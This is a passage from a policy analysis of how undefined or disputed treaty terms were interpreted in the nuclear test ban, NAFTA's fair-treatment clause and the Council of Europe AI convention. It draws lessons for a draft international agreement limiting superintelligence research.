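The same problem arises with the AI agent that improves by consulting its own notes and so escapes the draft agreement's training limits. The ABM negotiators defined what they wanted to ban by its function and listed the components only as current examples, whereas Scher and colleagues define a training run by a mechanism, the optimisation of parameters. To cover new methods, negotiators could define training as any process that lastingly improves what an AI system can do, "currently consisting of" pre-training and post-training. That definition would cover the agent, but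 it would need a threshold because it might also cover a company that gives a chatbot a better manual. If negotiators added a separate statement on future methods, it should say that the general limits still apply, because Sofaer built most of his textual case on a statement that did not say so. Both governments should also sign a minute recording the agreed meaning of "currently", so that nobody has to search one side's cables for it later.

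## The nuclear test ban: a central term left undefined

The ABM Treaty defined the systems it restricted, and the two governments argued about the definition. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (the test ban treaty) does not define its central term, "nuclear explosion". Under Article I, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". This clearly covers large blasts, but parties can dispute whether it covers experiments that release about as much nuclear energy as a few kilograms of ordinary explosive. The United States says the treaty bans those too, which is known as the zero-yield reading, and it accuses Russia and China of secret tests. Both countries deny the accusation.

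### What a very small test involves

When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The material is subcritical if each round of splitting is smaller than the last, so that the reaction dies out, and supercritical if each round is larger, so that the reaction grows. A full weapon test lets the reaction grow until the device blows apart.

In a subcritical experiment, scientists use conventional explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium that never sustains a chain reaction. The United States does this in tunnels in Nevada and regards it as lawful. In a hydronuclear experiment, a chain reaction starts to grow but stops very early. The nuclear energy released, or yield, may equal that of a few kilograms of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

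These experiments have some military value. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on what a state could learn from undetected tests. An experiment just above the point of criticality would help mainly with safety, computer codes and some simple weapon designs. A test with a yield of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a state improve its designs or show that a compact weapon works.

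### Five governments and five limits

States negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a researcher who reported on the talks as they happened, describes how the five recognised nuclear powers met privately to decide which activities the treaty would not ban. At first the United States, Russia, Britain and France all wanted to avoid a definition so that they could go on testing at low yields, but they disagreed about how low those yields should be. The figures below come from reports of closed meetings, and the Chinese one is the least certain.

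| State | Yield it reportedly wanted to allow in 1994 | Later public position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | "A true zero yield ban" (August 1995) |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms | No test explosion with "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small" (September 1995) |
| Russia | 10 tons | A ban "without any 'thresholds'" (May 1996) |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | "Zero", when asked about hydronuclear tests (August 1995) |
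| China | Perhaps 500 tons, if the others insisted on a limit | It had always opposed thresholds (March 1996) |

The American figure came from a safety standard. The United States considered a warhead safe if a sharp blow, such as a bullet strike, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. American negotiators publicly called for a comprehensive ban while their government privately counted any yield up to 1.8 kilograms as zero.

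China, which the United States now accuses of testing in secret, pressed harder than any other nuclear power for precise wording. In its first major statement it asked for "strict, precise and clear-cut texts", because it feared that loopholes would favour countries with better technology. It proposed banning any nuclear weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy". It also wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, which other delegations saw as a way around the whole ban.

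The five nuclear powers never agreed on a yield below which test explosions would be allowed. By the summer of 1995 the Pentagon was pushing for a limit of 500 tons of TNT equivalent, but a panel of scientists advising the US government found that tests below 1,000 tons would do little to keep existing weapons safe. France's decision to resume testing in the Pacific had set off protests and boycotts in many countries. On 10 August France endorsed an Australian draft of the ban, and the next day President Clinton backed the same draft and announced that it prohibited nuclear test explosions of any yield.

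Australia proposed the wording in March. Britain accepted it in April, adding that it should not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable. Observers took that as a reference to hydronuclear experiments. In September, Britain announced that the treaty should not permit even the smallest release of energy in a test explosion. The wording did not change between April and September, so the zero-yield reading depends heavily on what governments said about it.

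### How much the five agreed on

The best evidence for a common understanding is what the five discussed in private. They had been arguing about thresholds because some of them wanted to conduct hydronuclear experiments. When each state publicly gave up thresholds, the others would naturally have taken this to mean that it was giving up those experiments.

China's deletion of its own wording fits this account. In March 1996 it withdrew the phrase about releasing nuclear energy. According to Johnson, it did so because other states were still resisting a definition and the words seemed unnecessary, since everyone now seemed to understand the Australian text to mean zero. A government that wanted to allow small tests could nevertheless cite the deletion, as Bahrain cited its amendment to the Doha Minutes.

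"No threshold" means that no nuclear explosion is too small for the ban to cover, but it doesn't define when a release of energy becomes an explosion. A Russian lawyer could accept the May 1996 statement in full and still argue that a one-kilogram release inside a steel vessel is not an explosion in any ordinary sense. The British statement comes closer to ruling out this argument, though it too refers to a "test explosion". President Yeltsin spoke of banning "any size of test forever", but this was an oral remark at a summit. Russia's formal statement came a month later, and its ambassador surprised other diplomats by claiming that Russia had always opposed thresholds.

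Under the Vienna Convention, these statements are drafting history. They would have been stronger evidence if the delegations had adopted them together as an agreed statement. But "explosion" is ambiguous when the yield is equivalent to only a few kilograms of TNT, so Article 32 allows interpreters to use the record to determine its meaning, and the record supports a zero-yield reading. All five powers renounced thresholds, and none of the statements in the table reserves a right to hydronuclear experiments. Many non-nuclear states had also opposed any exemption for small tests, so this reading does not depend on a private bargain among the five.

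### What the Senate received in 1997

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997 with an analysis of each article (U.S. Senate, *Senate Treaty Document 105-28*, 1997). The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, which reproduces the part on the basic obligations, states that American negotiators decided at the outset that a definition was "unnecessary, and probably would be problematic".

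The analysis states that Article I bans explosions but not every activity that releases nuclear energy. Its examples of lawful activities include subcritical experiments, certain pulsed reactors, and lasers that compress tiny pellets of fuel until they undergo fusion. It claims that all the negotiating parties clearly understood this because of Clinton's announcement in August 1995. The announcement is weak evidence, since the other governments could have heard it without agreeing.

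The American list also shows that the amount of energy released cannot determine what is banned. A laser fusion experiment releases some nuclear energy, so a ban on any release would cover it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* uses a self-sustaining chain reaction as the criterion and reports that all five powers understand the treaty this way. Liang says the same of the negotiating parties generally and specifies that the reaction must be supercritical. This criterion is sensible, but the statements in the table refer to yields, thresholds and energy, not to criticality. The criterion also needs a qualification, because the fast burst reactors on the American list work by briefly going supercritical. A workable definition would have had to cover only weapons or explosive devices, and the negotiators would then have had to agree on what those were.

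Germany and Sweden proposed banning preparations for a test, but the other delegations did not agree. The American analysis concludes from this that a state may lawfully prepare to test. Johnson, however, thought the failed proposal was still useful because it left a record of concern that states might invoke later. The American analysis is more convincing, since the reasons it gives for the rejection include the difficulty of defining preparations and the cost of verifying a ban.

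The Senate refused consent to the treaty in 1999. The zero-yield reading therefore remains the American government's declared view, but it is not the kind of shared understanding between president and Senate that the Biden Condition protects.

### Accusations since 2001

American doubts about Russia predate the current dispute. In March 2001 the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted a *New York Times* report that US intelligence agencies were bitterly divided over whether Russia was secretly conducting very low-yield tests. A State Department compliance report in August 2019 said that China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but did not conclude that it had broken the treaty. Later reports accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame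 Game* criticized one of these annual reports for containing little evidence.

On 30 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to Fine Day Radio's *US reveals details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright later explained that the tests would not involve nuclear detonations. But Space War reported that in February Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, indicated that Trump had been serious about resuming tests.

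The most specific accusation came on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling" them, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves.

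China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. It also published an interview in which Ambassador Li Song said the international monitoring network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026).

Yeaw then released some of the evidence. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's test site, about 450 miles away, and that Yeaw thought it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart but could not tell what had caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, found the signal consistent with an explosion but could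 not rule out an earthquake because only one station had recorded it well, so it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Better analysis of the same signal may not settle the matter. The network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and it may detect much smaller ones near old test sites, where scientists can compare new signals with earlier recordings. Liang reports that decoupling in rock, as at China's site, could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons.

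### The rule and the facts

Officially, these exchanges are almost entirely about what happened rather than what the treaty means. DiNanno claimed that China hid its tests because "it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If so, China reads the rule much as the United States does and broke it knowingly. China denied testing and did not claim a right to test at low yields. Its spokesman urged the United States to uphold "the global consensus on the ban on nuclear testing".

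Governments may still disagree about the rule without saying so. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that the treaty does not define an explosion. He thought China and Russia might read it to allow small chain reactions as long as the blast does not get too big. This is an inference, and neither government has said it in public. But a government that held this view would have little reason to announce it, because denying that any test took place is simpler and doesn't commit the government to a reading that most other states would reject.

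How much the missing definition matters depends on the size of the alleged tests. Nobody could seriously deny that a test with a yield of hundreds of tons is an explosion, but a dispute over a yield of a few kilograms would depend on the definition even if China opened its site and its records. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reads the treaty as a zero-yield ban and therefore treats hydronuclear tests as violations, which is right if one accepts that reading. DiNanno also charges that China prepared for larger tests, but under the American government's own 1997 analysis, preparing for a test does not breach Article I.

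DiNanno explained that Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' moratoria. If the United States matched those tests, it would be conducting tests that it says the treaty forbids. It would also weaken the zero-yield reading, since other governments could cite the American tests as evidence that small chain reactions are acceptable.

### A treaty that is not in force

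The test ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. By 7 July 2026, when Tonga joined, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Nine of the 44 are missing. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* lists them:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
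- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia signed and ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

Britain and France have ratified the treaty. The United States, Russia and China, the other recognised nuclear powers, are only signatories. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it joins, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so the United States can argue that even this duty has lapsed. For Russia and China, it is harder to show that a one-kilogram experiment defeats the purpose of the whole treaty than that it breaches Article I.

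Each government has also declared a moratorium on testing, and DiNanno accused Russia and China of breaking theirs. Articles 31 to 33 do not apply to these moratoriums because they are not treaties. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had legally bound itself by announcing an end to its atmospheric tests, but it said that interpreters should read such promises restrictively. That approach would favour a government that claimed its moratorium covered only larger blasts.

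No court is likely to settle these questions. Even if the treaty were in force, two states could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agreed. Robert Floyd, who heads the monitoring organisation, told Kommersant in November 2026 that on-site inspections also have to wait until the treaty enters into force. Each government therefore judges its rivals' conduct itself and plans its response. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in the same month that Russia would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or another state tested. Such countermeasures could result from a mistaken belief about a rival's tests or from a sincere disagreement about what counts as a test.

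Better detection would help governments establish what happened in a suspected test, but it can't settle what the treaty prohibits. On 30 September the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

### The case for leaving a term undefined

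Diplomats sometimes leave a term vague on purpose because they cannot agree on its meaning but still want a treaty. In 1994 the limits on explosive yield that the nuclear powers reportedly favored ranged from 1.8 kilograms to several hundred tons. If the conference had insisted on settling the definition first, it might have ended up with a high threshold or no treaty. Leaving the term undefined kept the talks going until political developments outside Geneva led to a better outcome.

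Defining a banned activity also makes the ban easier to evade. If the treaty had banned yields above 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, weapons laboratories could have designed experiments for 1.7, and each state would have had to trust the others' measurements. A list of banned methods would have become outdated as methods changed, whereas "any other nuclear explosion" covers devices that nobody had thought of in 1996.

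The 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water also used nearly the same words without defining them. It is a weak precedent, though, because it allowed underground tests. States that could legally set off a large explosion underground had little reason to argue about whether a tiny release of energy counted as one.

### The case against

China objected in 1994 that ambiguity would favour the most technologically advanced states, but it can also favour the most secretive. The United States published its reading and gave it to legislators, who can hold officials to it. A government that publishes nothing can secretly adopt a looser reading, and its rivals will suspect it of doing so even if it hasn't. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) describes long-standing suspicions of this kind among the United States, Russia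 and China.

A definition could have helped even though it would not have made kilogram-sized tests detectable. Scientists and lawyers inside each government would have known what they could not approve. A state caught conducting a small test could not have claimed an honest misunderstanding. Governments could have argued about the evidence without wondering whether they meant the same thing by "test".

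The argument that vagueness makes agreement possible was strong in 1994 but much weaker by May 1996, when all five powers had publicly accepted a zero-yield ban. They could then have adopted a short agreed statement that Article I covers any test of a nuclear explosive device that produces a supercritical chain reaction, however small. Unlike a numerical limit, this would not have invited states to test up to a threshold. The negotiators were short of time, and Russia was angry about the zero-yield decision, so proposing the statement might have reopened the argument. But if any power had refused, the others would have learned before signing that they agreed less than they appeared to.

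### A phrase without a physical boundary

Leaving "materially advance toward ASI" undefined in the draft agreement to halt superintelligence would be riskier than leaving the test ban's central term undefined. A chain reaction either grows or dies out, which gives the test ban a physical boundary that governments could adopt, but there is no such point at which research progress becomes material. The phrase is still useful as a general ban because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The parties could keep it and adopt an agreed statement with examples of research that it covers and research that it does not, including a few difficult ones, such as a method that makes small models follow instructions more reliably. The American list of permitted nuclear activities partly served this purpose for the test ban, but only one government wrote it. If the parties could not agree on the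 difficult examples, they would at least know before signing that they interpreted the ban differently.

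## The North American trade agreement: binding interpretations and missing records

The parties to the test ban have no body that can settle what "explosion" means for all of them. The three governments behind the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had a body that could settle the meaning of their agreement, and in 2001 they used it to correct arbitrators who had read one clause more generously than the governments liked. In the same dispute, Canada's lawyers said they could find no drafting history for the clause, but later produced about 1,500 pages of it.

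NAFTA bound Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 until a new agreement replaced it in 2020. Under Chapter 11, a company that had invested in another member country could take that country's government to arbitration and claim damages. Companies that had no part in the negotiations could therefore bring cases about what the negotiators had agreed.

### A promise of fair treatment

In Article 1105, each government promised to give foreign investments treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment" and full protection and security. According to Brower's *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA*, the disputes were about two phrases. "International law" could mean all international law, including treaties, or only customary law, which sets a minimum standard for how states treat foreigners. There was also almost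 no precedent for judging whether treatment was "fair and equitable".

Between August 2000 and April 2001, three tribunals read the article broadly and ruled against the host government:

- In Metalclad v. Mexico, the arbitrators held that fair treatment included transparent regulation. A Canadian court later set aside part of the award, holding that "international law" in Article 1105 meant customary law.
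- In S.D. Myers v. Canada, a majority held that Canada had broken Article 1105 essentially because it had broken Article 1102, which forbids treating foreign investors worse than domestic ones.
- In Pope & Talbot v. Canada, the arbitrators held that fair and equitable treatment was an additional duty, on top of whatever international law required.

Pope & Talbot, an American lumber company, had three mills in British Columbia that needed export quotas from the Canadian government. When the company began its arbitration, the officials who ran the quotas opened a review of its records. The Government of Canada's case summary, *NAFTA*, says the tribunal criticized the officials for insisting on holding the review in Canada, although the company had its headquarters in Oregon. The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002) recounts that the officials also threatened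 to cut or end the company's quota and misrepresented its conduct to their minister.

The arbitrators had admitted that the word "including" counted against their reading. They relied mainly on other treaties, in which the NAFTA governments had promised some foreign investors fair treatment and, separately, treatment no worse than international law required. Article 1103 entitled NAFTA investors to treatment as good as any other country's investors received, so the arbitrators saw no point in denying them under Article 1105 what they could claim under Article 1103. This argument shows at most that the company could have relied on Article 1103, but it had withdrawn that claim. It doesn't show that "including" means "in addition to".

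### The ministers' note

Article 1131 provided that an interpretation by the Free Trade Commission, made up of the three countries' trade ministers, "shall be binding" on tribunals. On 31 July 2001, sixteen weeks after the Pope & Talbot ruling, the ministers signed the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001). They stated that Article 1105 prescribes the customary minimum standard, that fair and equitable treatment requires nothing beyond it, and that a breach of another provision does not establish a breach of Article 1105. The ministers thereby rejected the reasoning in Pope & Talbot and S.D. Myers, though they said they were only clarifying and reaffirming what the text meant.

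The Pope & Talbot arbitrators had found Canada liable but had not yet set the damages. Canada sent them the note in August without comment. The arbitrators asked whether Canada, as a member of the Commission, was judging its own case, and whether the ministers had known the note might affect a pending case. They also asked whether anyone had shown the ministers the negotiating history. None of the three governments answered that last question.

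### Interpretation or amendment?

The company argued that the ministers had in effect inserted the word "customary" into Article 1105. That would be an amendment, which Article 2202 required each country to approve through its own legal procedures. Canada replied that a tribunal had no power to question anything the Commission called an interpretation.

The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal rejected Canada's reply, reasoning that before the note could bind it, it had to decide for itself whether the note was an interpretation. The arbitrators wrote that if they had to choose, they would call the note an amendment, because international law has several sources, not only custom, and the word "customary" did not appear in any of the drafts they had seen. But they found the choice unnecessary. They treated the note as binding, even on the ruling they had already made, and asked whether Canada would still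 be liable under it.

That depended on what custom required. Canada relied on the Neer case of 1926, in which a claims commission held that a state breaches custom only if its conduct amounts to an outrage, bad faith or wilful neglect of duty. The arbitrators thought custom had changed since then, partly because states had concluded more than 1,800 investment treaties. They also held that the officials' conduct failed even Canada's test, so the note changed their reasoning but not the result. They awarded the company $407,646 plus interest.

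The remark about an amendment had no effect on the outcome, and the argument for it is mixed. The Canadian court in Metalclad had already read "international law" as customary law before the ministers wrote their note. The Pope & Talbot arbitrators fairly complained that the judge gave no reasons, but the ruling suggests the words can have that meaning. The article's heading, "Minimum Standard of Treatment", also supports the governments, because lawyers use that phrase for a rule of customary law.

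Brower thinks the ministers could properly use the note to exclude duties from other treaties, because Chapter 11 let investors sue only over listed NAFTA provisions, and a broad Article 1105 would have let them sue over other obligations indirectly. But he argues that the ministers also excluded general principles of law, meaning principles common to the main legal systems, such as due process. Because these principles had helped form the minimum standard, he considers excluding them an amendment beyond the Commission's powers. The distinction is persuasive, though its practical effect may be small if customary law already includes most of those principles.

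The next tribunal to face the question heard a claim by the Canadian steel company ADF against the United States. All three governments told it that arbitrators may not review the Commission's interpretations. Canada supported the American criticism of the Pope & Talbot award and pointed out that NAFTA awards do not bind later tribunals. According to Brower, most later tribunals accepted that the note kept independent treaty duties out of Article 1105, and nearly all of them ignored its exclusion of general principles. In Mondev v. United States, decided in October 2002, the arbitrators applied the note but also thought that the spread of investment treaties had influenced customary international law. The governments had settled which standard applied, but tribunals still decided how demanding it was.

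### The drafts Canada could not find

The company's lawyers had been seeking the negotiating record since 1997, when they asked the Canadian foreign ministry for it. The ministry replied by letter that there were no minutes of negotiating meetings, "nor any mutually agreed negotiating texts", that "have been or can be released publicly". This could mean either that the papers did not exist or that they were secret. Canadian law required the ministry to cite a legal ground for withholding papers, and it cited none, so the NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal later took the letter to mean that no such papers existed.

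At a hearing in November 2000, the arbitrators asked whether the negotiators had deliberately departed from the wording of earlier investment treaties. Canada referred them to a submission in which the United States said the departure was deliberate. The arbitrators then asked for any drafting history to support this, and Canada's counsel answered that he had "not been able to find any".

A year later the company's lawyers produced a document from another case, Methanex v. United States. In it, one of Mexico's negotiators recalled that several versions of Article 1105 had circulated, including one with the word "customary", which the negotiators had rejected. The United States denied that such a version existed but acknowledged having some negotiating records. The lawyers also found that Canada itself had cited NAFTA's drafting history in a 1996 dispute with the United States over farm tariffs.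 In March 2002 the arbitrators asked again, and on 12 April Canada handed over more than forty drafts.

The arbitrators called the 1997 letter "simply wrong" and counsel's assurance, "to put it generously, uninformed". They did not find it credible that the negotiators had forgotten the drafts. They also thought it almost certain that more papers existed, because nothing in the bundle explained the changes. Canada had to pay $120,200 in costs for this part of the case, and Shirlow and Waibel report that the arbitrators mentioned the late documents in the costs ruling.

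Some of the records Canada had failed to produce would have helped its case. The first eighteen drafts followed the earlier treaties, promising fair and equitable treatment and, in any case, no less than international law required. The final wording, which used "including", first appeared in the nineteenth draft, dated 26 August 1992. The arbitrators gave this little weight because the change came in a lawyers' revision, which would not normally alter policy. But a change from "and" to "including" is reasonable evidence that the negotiators did not want two separate duties, and it fits the American account that they departed from the earlier treaties deliberately. If the arbitrators had seen the drafts before April 2001, they might have read the article differently.

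The drafts are weaker evidence on the word "customary". No version contained the word, which supports the American denial, and the company could no longer argue that the negotiators had considered and removed it. The arbitrators relied instead on the word's absence. Shirlow and Waibel argue that an interpreter may draw conclusions from silence only if the record is complete, and these arbitrators had just complained that theirs was incomplete.

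The three governments published the drafts in July 2004. In a joint statement posted by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, they called the NAFTA texts "documents of historical value" and cited the public interest in them. The Government of Canada's *NAFTA Chapter 11* lists 43 texts, ending with the final one. It explains that, apart from the opening proposals, each draft recorded where the talks stood at the end of a meeting and was the starting point for the next. These drafts were therefore shared records, which makes them much better evidence than the internal American cables in the dispute over the ABM Treaty.

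### Who can see the record

Shirlow and Waibel found that most investment tribunals order governments to produce drafting history when a company asks for it. In Canfor v. United States, the American government objected that the text was clear and the drafts therefore irrelevant. The arbitrators ordered production anyway. They reasoned that two NAFTA governments in a dispute would both have had the papers, so fairness required giving the company the same opportunity. When the government being sued doesn't have the papers, some tribunals have asked the treaty's other parties for them. In Orascom v. Algeria, the arbitrators wrote to Belgium and Luxembourg.

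The Methanex tribunal was stricter. It refused to order production because the company had not shown why the ordinary rules of interpretation were not enough or how the drafts would confirm a reading. The arbitrators conceded that this was hard for a company that had not seen the drafts, but thought it could still explain why the text was unclear. They also thought drafting history was less likely to matter once the parties had agreed on an interpretation. A joint interpretation can therefore make it harder to obtain the documents that might show whether the interpretation changed the original deal.

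In Philip Morris v. Australia, the tribunal postponed the question until it knew more about the case. Waiting may save work, but a company then has to write its first full argument without the record.

A government that took part in the negotiations knows what the record contains and can choose which parts to mention. Its opponent may see only the pages that help the government's case and must guess what else to request. Tribunals cannot force a government to hand over documents, though they can make it pay costs or assume that the missing documents would have hurt its case. That assumption could be unfair to poorer states, whose archives may really be incomplete. Shirlow and Waibel found no case in which a tribunal had considered a government's objection that a search would be too burdensome.

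A state that joins an AI treaty after the negotiations would be in much the same position as Pope & Talbot, and without a tribunal it could not ask anyone to order the other parties to produce the negotiating record. The International Law Commission assumed that such a state could ask to see the record before joining. The NAFTA case shows that a government may reply, truthfully or not, that no record exists. Negotiators could prevent this by depositing an agreed set of drafts with the treaty and giving every new party access to them.

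### What a joint interpretation costs

The note's main advantage was speed. The ministers needed less than four months to replace several competing readings with one, whereas an amendment would have needed approval through three national procedures. Their note also bound every later NAFTA tribunal, while the ILO Committee of Experts' readings of conventions are not binding. The ministers spoke for the governments that had made the treaty, so they had a better claim than three arbitrators to decide what it should mean.

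But investors were suing these same ministers' governments. Ministers who can interpret the treaty in the middle of a case come close to deciding the case themselves, and the legislatures that had approved the words "international law" had no vote on narrowing them. If tribunals cannot review an interpretation at all, ministers can change any clause by calling the change an interpretation, but if every tribunal can review it freely, the interpretation settles very little. The best compromise is probably to let tribunals reject an interpretation only when the treaty's words cannot support it, and to apply new interpretations only to later cases. Under the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, a joint committee can set the date from which an interpretation is binding.

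The United States later wrote the customary standard into the text of new treaties, as Brower notes. This is slower, but it lets investors and legislators see the rule before they rely on it.

The Commission also needed consensus, which was fairly easy to reach in 2001 because all three governments faced claims from investors and would benefit from a narrower Article 1105. Parties to an arms control treaty usually disagree about its meaning because one reading restricts one side more than the other, so the government that benefits from the ambiguity has a strong reason to refuse a joint interpretation.

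Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to halt superintelligence would have this problem in its Executive Council, where the United States and China would both have to agree. Article III does not list interpretation among the council's powers. Suppose the United States counts a developer's four post-training runs together, China counts them separately, and the two cannot agree. No reading would then be authoritative. A NAFTA tribunal could decide a case even when the ministers had issued no interpretation, but the draft agreement sends the dispute back to the same two governments. The developer's government would gain from the delay, and the other might act on its own reading under Article XII, with sanctions or even force. The Director-General could use emergency powers to lower a threshold, but that would not settle which runs to add together. Negotiators could expressly empower the council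 to interpret the agreement and require it to send any question it cannot resolve to a panel with a neutral chair and a short deadline. They would also need to state which reading applies until the panel rules. The stricter one seems safer, although it would give the government that prefers it a reason to stall.

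## The Council of Europe convention on AI and its explanatory report

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, issued an article-by-article commentary together with its treaty on AI. Readers can therefore check the treaty against an official explanation without asking any government for its files. By contrast, the three NAFTA governments published their drafts ten years after the agreement took effect.

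The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must keep activities in the "lifecycle" of AI systems consistent with those three values. Most duties are general, such as adopting measures on transparency, non-discrimination and risk management. The convention sets no limit on computing power and requires each party only to "assess the need" for bans on certain uses.

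The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was not in force on 23 October 2026, when the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatures and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union made that ratification on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members. The signatories are the EU, fifteen Council members, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name.

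### Who wrote the explanatory report, and what it is worth

The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the convention, with the participation of the 46 members, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the members' governments, adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The ministers' copy of the *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) bears the same date and the negotiating committee's name. It lists no individual author and refers throughout to "the Drafters". Letters reproduced by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) show that the draft treaty was ready first and a draft of the report followed by 26 March.

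In the final version, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the explanatory report "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the convention, although it may help readers understand it.

The explanatory report is almost certainly a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention. It would be context under Article 31 only if the parties had accepted it as related to the treaty. The committee only submitted it to the ministers, who could not accept it on behalf of the United States or Japan, and the disclaimer is further evidence against treating it as context. A government arguing that it is context would point out that the ministers had the report before them when they adopted the treaty and that every signatory could read it before signing, but neither fact shows that the parties accepted it.

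Other explanatory reports have different standing. In the report on the Council's 2018 update of its data protection convention, the drafters wrote that the report was part of the context for interpreting the convention, because the Committee of Ministers had endorsed it. The Hague Conference on Private International Law asks named rapporteurs to write its reports. Elisa Pérez-Vera, who wrote the report on the 1980 child abduction convention, cautioned that the conference had not approved it and that parts of it might be subjective. In *Abbott v. Abbott* (2010), the US Supreme Court left open whether her report deserved more weight than a scholarly commentary.

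The AI convention's explanatory report is good evidence by the standards of supplementary means of interpretation. It predates any dispute, often gives reasons, and was available to states that might join later. Its main weakness is that it presents only an agreed account and does not record who objected to what. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a sentence records a bargain among governments or an official's attempt to tidy one up. The difference can matter, as it did when the International Labour Office's 1948 summary on strikes went further than most governments' replies.

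Some passages in the explanatory report are stronger evidence of meaning than others. The drafters call their definition of "public authority" a "shared understanding", and it includes private persons who exercise official powers. If a party argued that a company issuing fines under a government mandate was not a public authority, that passage would be strong evidence of a special meaning under Article 31(4). Under its disclaimer, the report is not binding, but the drafters' statements about their own intentions are no less useful as evidence.

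### The choice about private companies

Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other private actors in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

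The text alone doesn't show how little a party could do under the second option. The word "appropriate" is vague. One government could argue that encouraging companies to behave well is a measure, and another could reply that only law can address a risk.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report helps both governments. The drafters explain that a party need not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative and even voluntary measures, but that addressing risks "is not merely acknowledging those risks" and requires a party to adopt or maintain measures of some kind. They also expect parties that take the second option to develop their approach over time. This fits the wording of Article 3, so an interpreter could use the report to confirm that voluntary schemes can count, or to settle the point if "appropriate" still seemed ambiguous.

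Suppose the United States ratified the convention and declared that its "other appropriate measures" consisted of the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Another party could object that the accord leaves out most of the private uses the convention is about, such as an employer's hiring software or a bank's credit scoring. This objection rests on the convention's text, and the explanatory report contains nothing to rebut it. The other party could not object merely because the accord is voluntary.

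The Dutch database records three declarations on private companies:

| Party | Date | Declared approach |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take "other appropriate measures", without naming any |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI to companies that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU, through its AI Act |

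The convention itself requires these declarations and gives them their effect, so they are neither reservations nor interpretative declarations. The United States, Britain and the other signatories can wait until they ratify to submit theirs.

Norway's declaration is the simplest. Ukraine's mostly repeats the wording of Article 3, so the other parties can learn from it which option Ukraine chose but almost nothing about what Ukrainian companies will have to do. The drafters seem to have wanted more, since they give legal certainty and transparency in their report as the reasons for requiring declarations.

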